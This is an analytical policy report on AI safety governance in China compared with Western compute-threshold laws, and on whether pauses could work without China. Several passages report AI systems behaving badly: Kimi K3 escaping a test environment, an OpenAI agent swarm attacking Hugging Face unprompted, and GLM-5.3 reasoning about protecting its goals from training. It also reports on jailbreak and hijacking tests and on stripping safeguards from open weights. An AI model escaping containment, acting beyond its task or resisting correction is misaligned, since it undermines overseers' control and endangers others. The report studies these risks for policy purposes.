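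The framework is not binding, but the American think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) expects it to influence technical standards and possibly regulation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC updates the framework to keep its influence without passing new binding rules. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, and the regulator also drew attention to loss of control and biological risks that month (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*).

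Chinese policymakers have been preparing for AI that escapes human control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). However, most see AI as powerful but governable, according to a CNA article with the same headline. One major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term (AI Safety in China).

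In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its early priorities include standards for AI agents and safety guardrails. Two groups of legal scholars want a general AI law to cover extreme risks, including loss of control, but according to AI Safety in China, it is unclear whether or when China will pass one.

### Voluntary commitments

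At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework defining the risks they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks within limits. Z.ai signed at the summit, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. 01.AI has since dropped out of the field, so only two of the nine Chinese companies within nine months of the frontier have signed.

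AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments by October 2025, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

More Chinese companies have signed pledges at home. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised red-teaming and dedicated safety teams in commitments made through the AI Industry Alliance. Companies renewed these commitments in July 2025 through the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as China's self-declared counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. DeepSeek did not sign the second time. In February 2026, 13 companies signed separate commitments on AI agents.

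The state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further than the companies. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published a risk management framework that sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that developers should not accept. The laboratory also tested leading models for abilities such as cyberattack, deception and self-replication, and found that none had crossed a red line.

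The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tests models from companies that sign up. In July 2025 it published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". CAICT reports most of its results without naming the models, so customers can't avoid the risky ones and rival developers can't check the findings.

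CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark in February 2026, but its testing plans for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. CAICT also has no power to stop a model's release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that in both China and the United States, the bodies that can test frontier models are not the ones that can regulate them.

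Some companies now take precautions with individual models. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026 but delayed releasing its weights for safety reasons. A Concordia AI researcher believed no Chinese developer had publicly given such a reason before, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The weights were public by 22 October (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026). ByteDance set up a new safety department, and Moonshot restricted the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model.

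Case-by-case measures like these are easier to abandon under commercial pressure than a published framework, which commits a company before it knows which model will be affected. Asia Society found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority of their own. Several people told Asia Society that American chip controls make this worse by leaving less computing power for safety tests. That may be partly true, but testing a finished model usually takes far less computing power than training one.

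### Safeguards in outside tests

Outside tests of Z.ai's safeguards have had mixed results. CAISI sent 30 openly malicious requests about hacking to GLM-5.2, and the model refused most of them, even when the testers used a publicly known *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around safeguards. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused.

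GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models in the test, but many more than the American ones. It did better against *hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. It also withstood new attacks longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American models.

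CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, while the American models had the extra filters that their developers provide to the public, so the comparison is not quite like for like. Z.ai's own service may block more requests than the tests suggest. But someone who downloads the weights could get the model to answer at least as many requests as it did in the tests, because they can also remove the safeguards inside the model. Research from May 2026 showed that this is quick and easy, according to Lawfare.

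Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. In August, K3 escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet, according to a 2026 letter from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP. American developers have had similar failures, including one at OpenAI in July.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied a different problem in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026). GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would affect future models. It appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals, which would make a model harder to correct. China's registration tests examine a model's answers to the public, so they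 are not designed to find such reasoning.

Concordia AI's monitoring found a similar imbalance across frontier models in the first quarter of 2026. Safeguards against misuse improved, while safety against loss of control stagnated.

### Western laws and their compute thresholds

California, New York and the European Union have laws that apply to developers of the largest models, wherever the developers are based. All three use training compute to decide which models need the most scrutiny.

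- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new model of that size and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including loss of control.
- **New York's RAISE Act**, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and the same compute threshold. It takes effect in January 2027.
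- **The EU AI Act** presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

Developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code is voluntary, and no Chinese companies were among the signatories announced in August 2025. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act.

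The table compares the thresholds with the estimated training compute of Chinese models. The estimate for V4.1-Flash assumes 35 trillion training tokens, as do several of the others.

| Model | Estimated operations | EU threshold (10²⁵) | California and New York (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.2 to 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| MiniMax M4 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
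| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Borderline | Below |
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Borderline | Below |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |

The EU's threshold therefore covers at least three of these models. It probably also covers V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0, because their estimates include only pretraining, while the EU also counts later stages such as reinforcement learning.

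None of the models comes close to the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Even if Moonshot used twice as many tokens for K3 as the estimate assumes, the total would be less than half the threshold. K3.1 Pro would exceed it only if its reinforcement learning had taken about three times as much computing power as K3's pretraining, compared with a fifth for MiniMax's M4.

This could change soon. Another jump in training compute like the one from K2 Thinking to K3 would take Moonshot past 10²⁶ operations. But a larger model won't necessarily reach that threshold. If ByteDance's planned model has 5 trillion parameters and activates the same share of them as K3, it would need about 90 trillion training tokens to get there.

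Fixed thresholds also cover less as algorithms improve. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, K3's training in July 2026 was equivalent to about 10²⁶ operations with the algorithms of September 2025, when California adopted SB 53. But the law counts actual operations, so K3 is well below the threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below it too, which suggests that the threshold is too high, not that it favors China. V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek says beat Kimi K3 on several benchmarks, is below even the EU's lower threshold.

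The European Commission can classify a sufficiently capable model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing power cost more than $5 million. Such a clause could reach Chinese models below the main threshold, but the state would have to prove the distillation.

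California also limits its risk-framework requirement to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Z.ai and StepFun earned far less than that in 2025, so neither would have had to publish a framework on the basis of that year's revenue, even with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are far above the revenue threshold.

### Enforcing the laws without a local office

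The EU AI Act applies to any company that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, including by publishing the weights for download. A developer outside the EU must first appoint a representative there to deal with regulators. Open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they pose systemic risk, so Moonshot needs a representative for Kimi K3 even though the weights are free.

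Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alibaba, 3% would be about $5 billion. For a company with Z.ai's 2025 revenue, the maximum would be €15 million, about a sixth of that revenue. Collecting a fine from a Chinese company with no European assets would be difficult, because Chinese courts are unlikely to enforce a foreign regulator's fine.

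The Commission's stronger power is to limit access to the European market by ordering a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A data protection case shows how this might work. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company argued that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. Regulators can put similar pressure on cloud companies, websites that host models, and European businesses that build products with those models.

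This pressure works best on companies that sell a service. MiniMax, for example, has many foreign customers and would lose revenue if it left Europe. The pressure works poorly on weights that people have already downloaded, and a developer that earns nothing in Europe would lose little by leaving.

A developer may also avoid the EU. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market takes on the developer's duties. Regulators can then hold that company responsible, but a small software company can't retrain a trillion-parameter model to correct a dangerous flaw.

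American states have fewer options. California's attorney general could sue a Chinese company that does business in the state, and a court could act against its American assets. Alibaba has data centres in the United States and shares listed in New York, but DeepSeek has far fewer assets there. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions of dollars in funding.

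## Whether rules for a few Western laboratories could leave Chinese developers out

Western laws only partly apply to Chinese developers, and the slowdowns that American laboratories proposed in 2026 would at first bind only those laboratories. Whether such rules could work without China depends largely on how long it takes to correct a dangerous AI system and how long a Chinese company would need to build an equally capable one.

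### The argument step by step

The case against rules that bind only the leaders runs as follows:

1. A dangerous ability appears first in a model from one of the leading American companies.
2. The leaders need *C* months to correct the problem.
3. A Chinese developer builds a model with the same ability *L* months after the American one appeared. *L* is a forward-looking lag.
4. Nothing obliges the Chinese developer to wait for the correction or to use it.
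5. If *C* is longer than *L*, an uncorrected Chinese system therefore exists before anyone knows how to correct it.

Rules that cover only the leaders can still work if *C* is shorter than *L*, or if the fix spreads to the followers. The table compares when the fix would be ready with when the Chinese model would arrive.

| Time needed for correction | *L* = 4 months | *L* = 8 months | *L* = 14 months |
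|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = 3 (a patch) | 1 month before | 5 months before | 11 months before |
| *C* = 12 (a new training method) | 8 months after | 4 months after | 2 months before |
| *C* = 36 (a long halt) | 32 months after | 28 months after | 22 months after |

If a fix is ready in time, the leaders can stop, repair their models and start again before anyone overtakes them. The fix makes the Chinese model safe only if its developer adopts it too. Otherwise, the leaders' corrected AI has to protect everyone else, for example by finding and closing software flaws before attackers use them.

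Followers also need time to build the fix into their models. If this takes *A* months, an uncorrected system is in use for *C* + *A* − *L* months. If the fix takes three months to develop and three more to adopt, and the lag is four months, that is two months. If the followers never adopt the fix, the danger continues indefinitely, however quickly the leaders found it.

Of the three values for *L*, eight and 14 months are more realistic than four. The summer's lag of four to six months was backward-looking, while July's projections ranged from 8.6 months for Moonshot to as much as 14.4 for Chinese developers as a group. The fastest follower sets *L*, so the average matters less. Leaders can also lengthen *L* by keeping a dangerous model to themselves, because outsiders then can't train on its outputs.

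Much less is known about *C*. Adding a filter or retraining a model for a few weeks might take three months. A new training method takes longer because researchers have to find it, test it and train a model with it. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" of work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That would put *C* at 12 to 24 months, longer than all but the most favourable value of *L*.

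In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. In September Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. On that timeline, American companies would reach this ability between March and September 2027, and a Chinese developer eight months behind would reach it between November 2027 and May 2028. If the ability appeared in March 2027 and correcting it took a year, the fix would come four months after a Chinese model with the same ability.

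### Four kinds of regime

| Regime | Can it leave Chinese developers out? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules without delay | Yes, but it does not make their models safer | Indefinitely |
| A short slowdown that spends the lead | Yes, once | *L* months at most |
| A fix that others adopt | Yes, if they want the fix | Until they reach the dangerous ability |
| An indefinite halt | No | *L* months at most |

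**Safety rules without delay** include outside testing, incident reports and protection against theft. For the first *L* months, only the leaders' models have the new ability, so rules for the leaders cover every model that poses the danger. As an invented example, if three leaders each have an independent 95% chance of catching their dangerous systems in time, rules that raise each chance to 99% increase the chance that all three succeed from 86% to 97%. Once 12 unregulated developers, each with a 95% chance, have the same ability, the rules increase the chance that everyone succeeds only from 46% to 52%. In this example, the rules are worth having without China, but their benefit shrinks as followers catch up.

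AISI describes the months-long lag in hacking ability as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. This doesn't require Chinese cooperation, but it works only if defenders get that access and fix their systems in time.

A short slowdown would use up the leading developers' advantage. Suppose they are eight points ahead of Chinese developers on a capability index, and both sides normally improve by 14 points a year. If the leaders stopped completely, Chinese developers would catch up in about seven months. If the leaders slowed to half speed, they would stay ahead for almost 14 months but make seven months' worth of progress. Either way, they would have about seven extra months for safety work. A partial slowdown therefore doesn't create more time than a full stop, though companies may accept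 it more easily.

A seven-month lead is long enough to finish a three-month patch, but not to develop a new training method that takes a year. Once the leading laboratories have used up their lead, the next dangerous ability could appear in China and the United States at the same time. A slowdown without China therefore gives them time to solve only one problem, unless they rebuild their lead afterwards.

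Chinese companies can adopt a safety technique without being bound by any rule, but they need a reason to use it. They have one if it also makes their models more useful. Training on human ratings began partly as safety research and spread to nearly every developer because it also made chatbots more helpful. Amodei relies on such adoption in his November essay, which argues that other companies can use safety techniques once somebody publishes them.

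If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a fix that adds 30% to the compute needed for training delays its user by only about five weeks. But the leading Chinese developer changes every few months, so that delay could lose a company first place in China. Chip controls lengthen *L*, but they may also lengthen *A* by leaving less computing power for safety.

Open weights limit which fixes can spread. AISI points out that monitoring, filters and bans on abusive users all require control over access to the model, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. If a three-month patch is a better filter, it may therefore do nothing for an open Chinese model. A new training method could help, but only in models trained after it was discovered.

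**An indefinite halt** fails without China's participation at every lag in the table. If the leaders stopped for 36 months and the lag was 14 months, Chinese developers would spend 22 months at or beyond the level that had alarmed the leaders. The main exception would be if Chinese progress depended so heavily on American models that it nearly stopped too, but Chinese companies' own advances in attention mechanisms and reinforcement learning make this unlikely.

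Extending a halt to only the leading Chinese companies would not help for long. In early December, four Chinese companies were within six months of the public frontier and nine were within nine months. If the four agreed to stop, some of the other five might need only about three months more to reach the same level. A long halt, unlike a short slowdown, therefore has to include companies that seem too far behind to pose a risk when it begins.

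### What the laboratories have proposed

The idea of a joint pause dates back to at least 2023, when *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that all frontier developers pause certain research when tests reveal sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic again said it wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, and promised to help build the systems that a credible pause would need, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI argued for a different approach the same week. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that Anthropic's proposal required well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and others to be able to verify that they had. The commentary concluded that the plan could not work without both the United States and China.

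On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It asked Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

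Amodei's plan of September has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
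3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and verifiable.

The plan therefore starts with rules that cause little delay, then adds a slowdown that uses up some of the lead, and deals with China last. Amodei rejects a complete stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The common limits that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed would depend partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One problem is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would not have stopped Moonshot from turning K3 into K3.1 Pro. The other measurements in Pachocki's proposal would have to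 account for reinforcement learning.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the companies were coming to agree that a slowdown might be necessary, but that none could risk slowing down alone. Calling this a prisoner's dilemma may be too pessimistic. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by continuing even if everyone else stops, so an agreement needs penalties. If each company would prefer to slow down as long as the others did, they are in an *assurance game*. An agreement might then need only reliable checks, which evaluators inside the companies could provide. Outsiders can't tell from public statements which of the two situations the companies are in.

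Antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors, might prevent even willing companies from agreeing to a joint pause, according to Felstead (2026) in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need government support.

### Does the lead buy enough time?

Those who think the rules could leave Chinese developers out want to protect the American lead and then use part of it for safety. Anthropic argues that democracies already have a large advantage in computing power and mainly need to avoid helping China catch up. Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

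The case for this view is stronger than it looks from published lags, because the time leaders have if they halt is the forward-looking lag, which is longer. AI that speeds up research could also shorten *C*. If it cut the time needed to develop a new training method from 12 months to six, the fix would be ready before a follower eight months behind caught up.

American companies also compete with each other. Anthropic can't use an eight-month lead over Moonshot to slow down if OpenAI and Google are only weeks behind Anthropic. The American companies can use the lead only together, so a plan that leaves China out still has to bind all of them. Supporters of such a plan can reply that legislation could do this. American law already applies to these companies, which makes them easier to bind than Chinese ones.

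The lead might also be shorter than its defenders think. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, published in a newspaper that Alibaba owns, Chow (2026) reported that the American advantage seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks when Moonshot and Alibaba announced new models in July. Later tests did not support so small a gap. The greater weakness of relying on the lead is that nobody can promise a fix in less than *L* months. A government that relies on it should decide beforehand what it will do if month *L* approaches without a fix.

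### Binding every developer

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a Californian research organisation, argues that humanity does not yet know how to build *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, without losing control of it. On that view *C* is long and unknown, so leaving out any capable developer would defeat the purpose. MIRI's draft international agreement, published in 2025, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China with three main sets of rules:

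- No one may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and smaller runs above 10²² need monitoring.
- Owners must register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and allow inspectors to monitor it.
- Countries restrict research that would make dangerous AI easier to build.

The training limit is strict enough to rule out even DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would need about five years to reach the limit, so small unregistered clusters pose little immediate danger.

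Verification is harder for clusters of intermediate size than for large data centres, which are easier to find by satellite. A thousand H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month, and they fit in an ordinary building. Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China differ by more than a million H100-equivalents, so inspectors would not know how many chips they were looking for.

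The designers of such an agreement can reply that a secret cluster of this size does not put its owner near the frontier. A thousand H100s would need about 21 months to pretrain a model like Kimi K3, which took at least 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. But if algorithms kept becoming six times as efficient each year, then in less than two years a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model as good as K3. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Slower research would keep the limit on operations effective for longer, but inspectors can't check research by counting, as they can with chips.

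An agreement this strict would also require both governments to give up most of what they hope to gain from AI, and neither has shown any sign of doing so. MIRI's proposal suits a correction that takes 36 months or longer, but it goes far beyond what is needed for one that takes three months.

### A deal between Washington and Beijing

Binding every developer may not require negotiating with each one. If Beijing can direct its companies, an agreement between the US and Chinese governments would cover all the Chinese companies near the frontier and most of the others. Beijing has intervened quickly before, as in November 2020, when Chinese regulators stopped Ant Group's share listing two days before trading was due to begin. Washington can also act fast. In June 2026 its restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026).

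An agreement between the United States and China would leave few developers outside it. The French company Mistral was nearly 16 months behind the frontier at the end of 2025. If Mistral was the closest developer outside the two countries and stayed that far behind, the two governments would have more than a year before the agreement had to include Europe. They could use that time to recruit other countries, although companies might also move researchers and chips to places outside the agreement.

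The two governments held several rounds of talks on AI in 2026:

- **May, Beijing.** American media reported that the summit agenda included unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons and the misuse of open-source tools, according to The Wire China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed afterwards that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper).
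- **September, Washington.** Negotiators discussed AI the weekend before Xi's state visit, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. The two presidents then agreed on regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for reporting incidents.
- **November, Shenzhen.** Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said after the meeting (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).
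- **December, Miami.** The presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in the middle of the month.

The Chinese and American accounts of the September agreement match on the main points. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported both the dialogue and the incident channel. China's summary of the talks added that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the summit overall, but cited analysts who thought working groups could keep problems from escalating.

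Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange could shorten *A*, because Chinese testers would learn what to look for before their own companies reached the same ability. An early warning through the incident channel could do the same. But Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to report (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

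*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development. The military agreement covers who decides to use force, not how capable AI becomes. So far, the talks support the spread of a fix much more than a halt in development.

Two American think tanks want the talks to go further. The Center for American Progress did not expect the September talks to produce a treaty, but wanted the two sides to discuss loss of control openly and begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that Washington use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare verification methods. Early preparation matters because *L* may be only eight months, and governments that began designing inspections only after discovering a dangerous ability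 could use up most of that time before the first inspection.

Beijing also has less control over its companies than the case of Ant suggests. China's internet regulator enforces its AI rules unevenly, and officials could miss smuggled chips and private clusters. Supporters of a deal can answer that stopping a dozen companies from training very large models is easier than policing thousands of chatbots. A company needs tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity to stay near the frontier, and most of the companies closest to it are Alibaba, Tencent or businesses they partly own.

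It is harder to tell whether Beijing would want to stop them. Washington could suspect China of continuing in secret, and Beijing could suspect that an American proposal was meant to preserve the American lead. Combining pacing with tighter chip controls, as Amodei favours, strengthens Beijing's suspicion. It also lets Washington offer to relax some controls in exchange for inspections, but doing so would shorten *L* if the deal later collapsed.

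### Deterrence between states

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in 2025 by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes how states could restrain one another through threats instead of trust. Its central idea is *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would disrupt the project. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Expecting this response would deter each state from trying.

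Deterrence has the advantage of needing no treaty or goodwill. China could threaten an American project that raced ahead, and the United States could threaten a Chinese project that continued during an American halt. The threat would lengthen the test's *L* by making followers afraid to go on.

The threat works only if a state knows when a rival is close to the line, however. Moonshot improved K3 substantially in 14 weeks, on top of pretraining it had already finished, and that kind of progress leaves few signs visible by satellite. Because several Chinese companies are close together in capability, an attack on the most advanced one might also gain only weeks or months. Any attack on a nuclear power's data centres risks war.

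Defenders of deterrence can reply that it doesn't need perfect information. Governments spy on each other's companies, and the largest projects need sites that are hard to hide. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends clarifying the steps of escalation in advance and placing data centres away from cities, so that a crisis would do less harm.

These answers make deterrence more plausible against a huge national project than against a careless company. A model from the sixth-best Chinese developer might contribute to a disaster even if nobody built it to dominate the world, and the Chinese government might not know it was dangerous. Deterrence could support a limit both governments agreed on, but it doesn't give developers a way to correct their models.

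### Are Chinese companies racing for superintelligence?

Leaving Chinese developers out would matter less if they weren't trying to reach the most dangerous levels of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the House Select Committee on the CCP in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers do not aim for artificial general intelligence. Their plans treat AI as a way to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services. Chan thinks most of the Chinese industry is also more concerned with efficiency, adoption and robots than with general intelligence. Gul similarly contrasts American attempts at general intelligence with Chinese interest in practical uses.

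The chip shortage supports this account, since a company without enough chips for the largest models has reason to concentrate on cheaper ones. If the leaders stopped, Chinese companies would also feel less commercial pressure to follow them. They might compete on price for years, and *L* could be much longer than their recent pace implies.

Chan adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about trying to achieve general intelligence. Policymakers' goals could also change if American models began to give the United States a large military or economic advantage. And a company can build something dangerous without aiming for superintelligence. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model sold largely for coding, completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The Carnegie Endowment expected in May that Chinese models would soon match the abilities of Mythos and GPT-5.5 and pose comparable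 risks.

Someone who holds the different-goals view can accept all this and still reasonably argue that hacking ability is a much smaller step than superintelligence. The lack of a Chinese race to superintelligence is a good reason to doubt that China would rush to build it as soon as America stopped. But it gives little reason to expect Chinese companies to stop short of abilities that American models already have, because ordinary customers will pay for most of them.

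### China as a reason not to regulate

Opponents of American AI regulation often argue that it would let China win. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Bessent has called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use, AsiaOne reported. The argument holds only if regulation slows American companies enough that they lose the lead, and if losing it would be worse than the harm the rules prevent.

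How much a rule slows the leaders depends on its design. Suppose again that they are eight points ahead and that both sides would otherwise gain 14 points a year:

| Rule | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|
| A month of outside tests before each release, while work on the next model continues | The lead in released models shrinks by one month, once |
| Requirements that make the leaders' progress 10% slower | The lead shrinks by 1.4 points a year and lasts almost six years |
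| A complete halt | The lead lasts about seven months |

The 10% is an assumption, and the figure could be higher for a badly designed rule. But a sound argument against a unilateral halt does not automatically apply to a month of testing. Some rules even lengthen the lead, *L*. Requiring companies to guard their models against theft, for example, makes the models harder for competitors to copy.

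The third premise is also weaker than it looks. It often depends on the idea that whoever first builds something like general intelligence wins, a zero-sum view that The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises. If that view were right and the first system did what its owners wanted, even a small delay might decide a close race. But if the system escaped its owners' control, they would not have won by building it first, and skipping the tests would have made the loss of control more likely.

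Opponents of regulation can still point out that small rules add up, and that legislators who accept one delay may accept another. That is a reason to estimate how many months of delay each rule would cause and compare the total with Chinese developers' current lag. Opponents who make this argument also need to say what they would do about China without regulation at home. Amodei and Mowshowitz both support bills that would tighten controls on chips and the equipment for making them, which would place the burden of preserving the lead on chipmakers and their Chinese customers instead of on safety.
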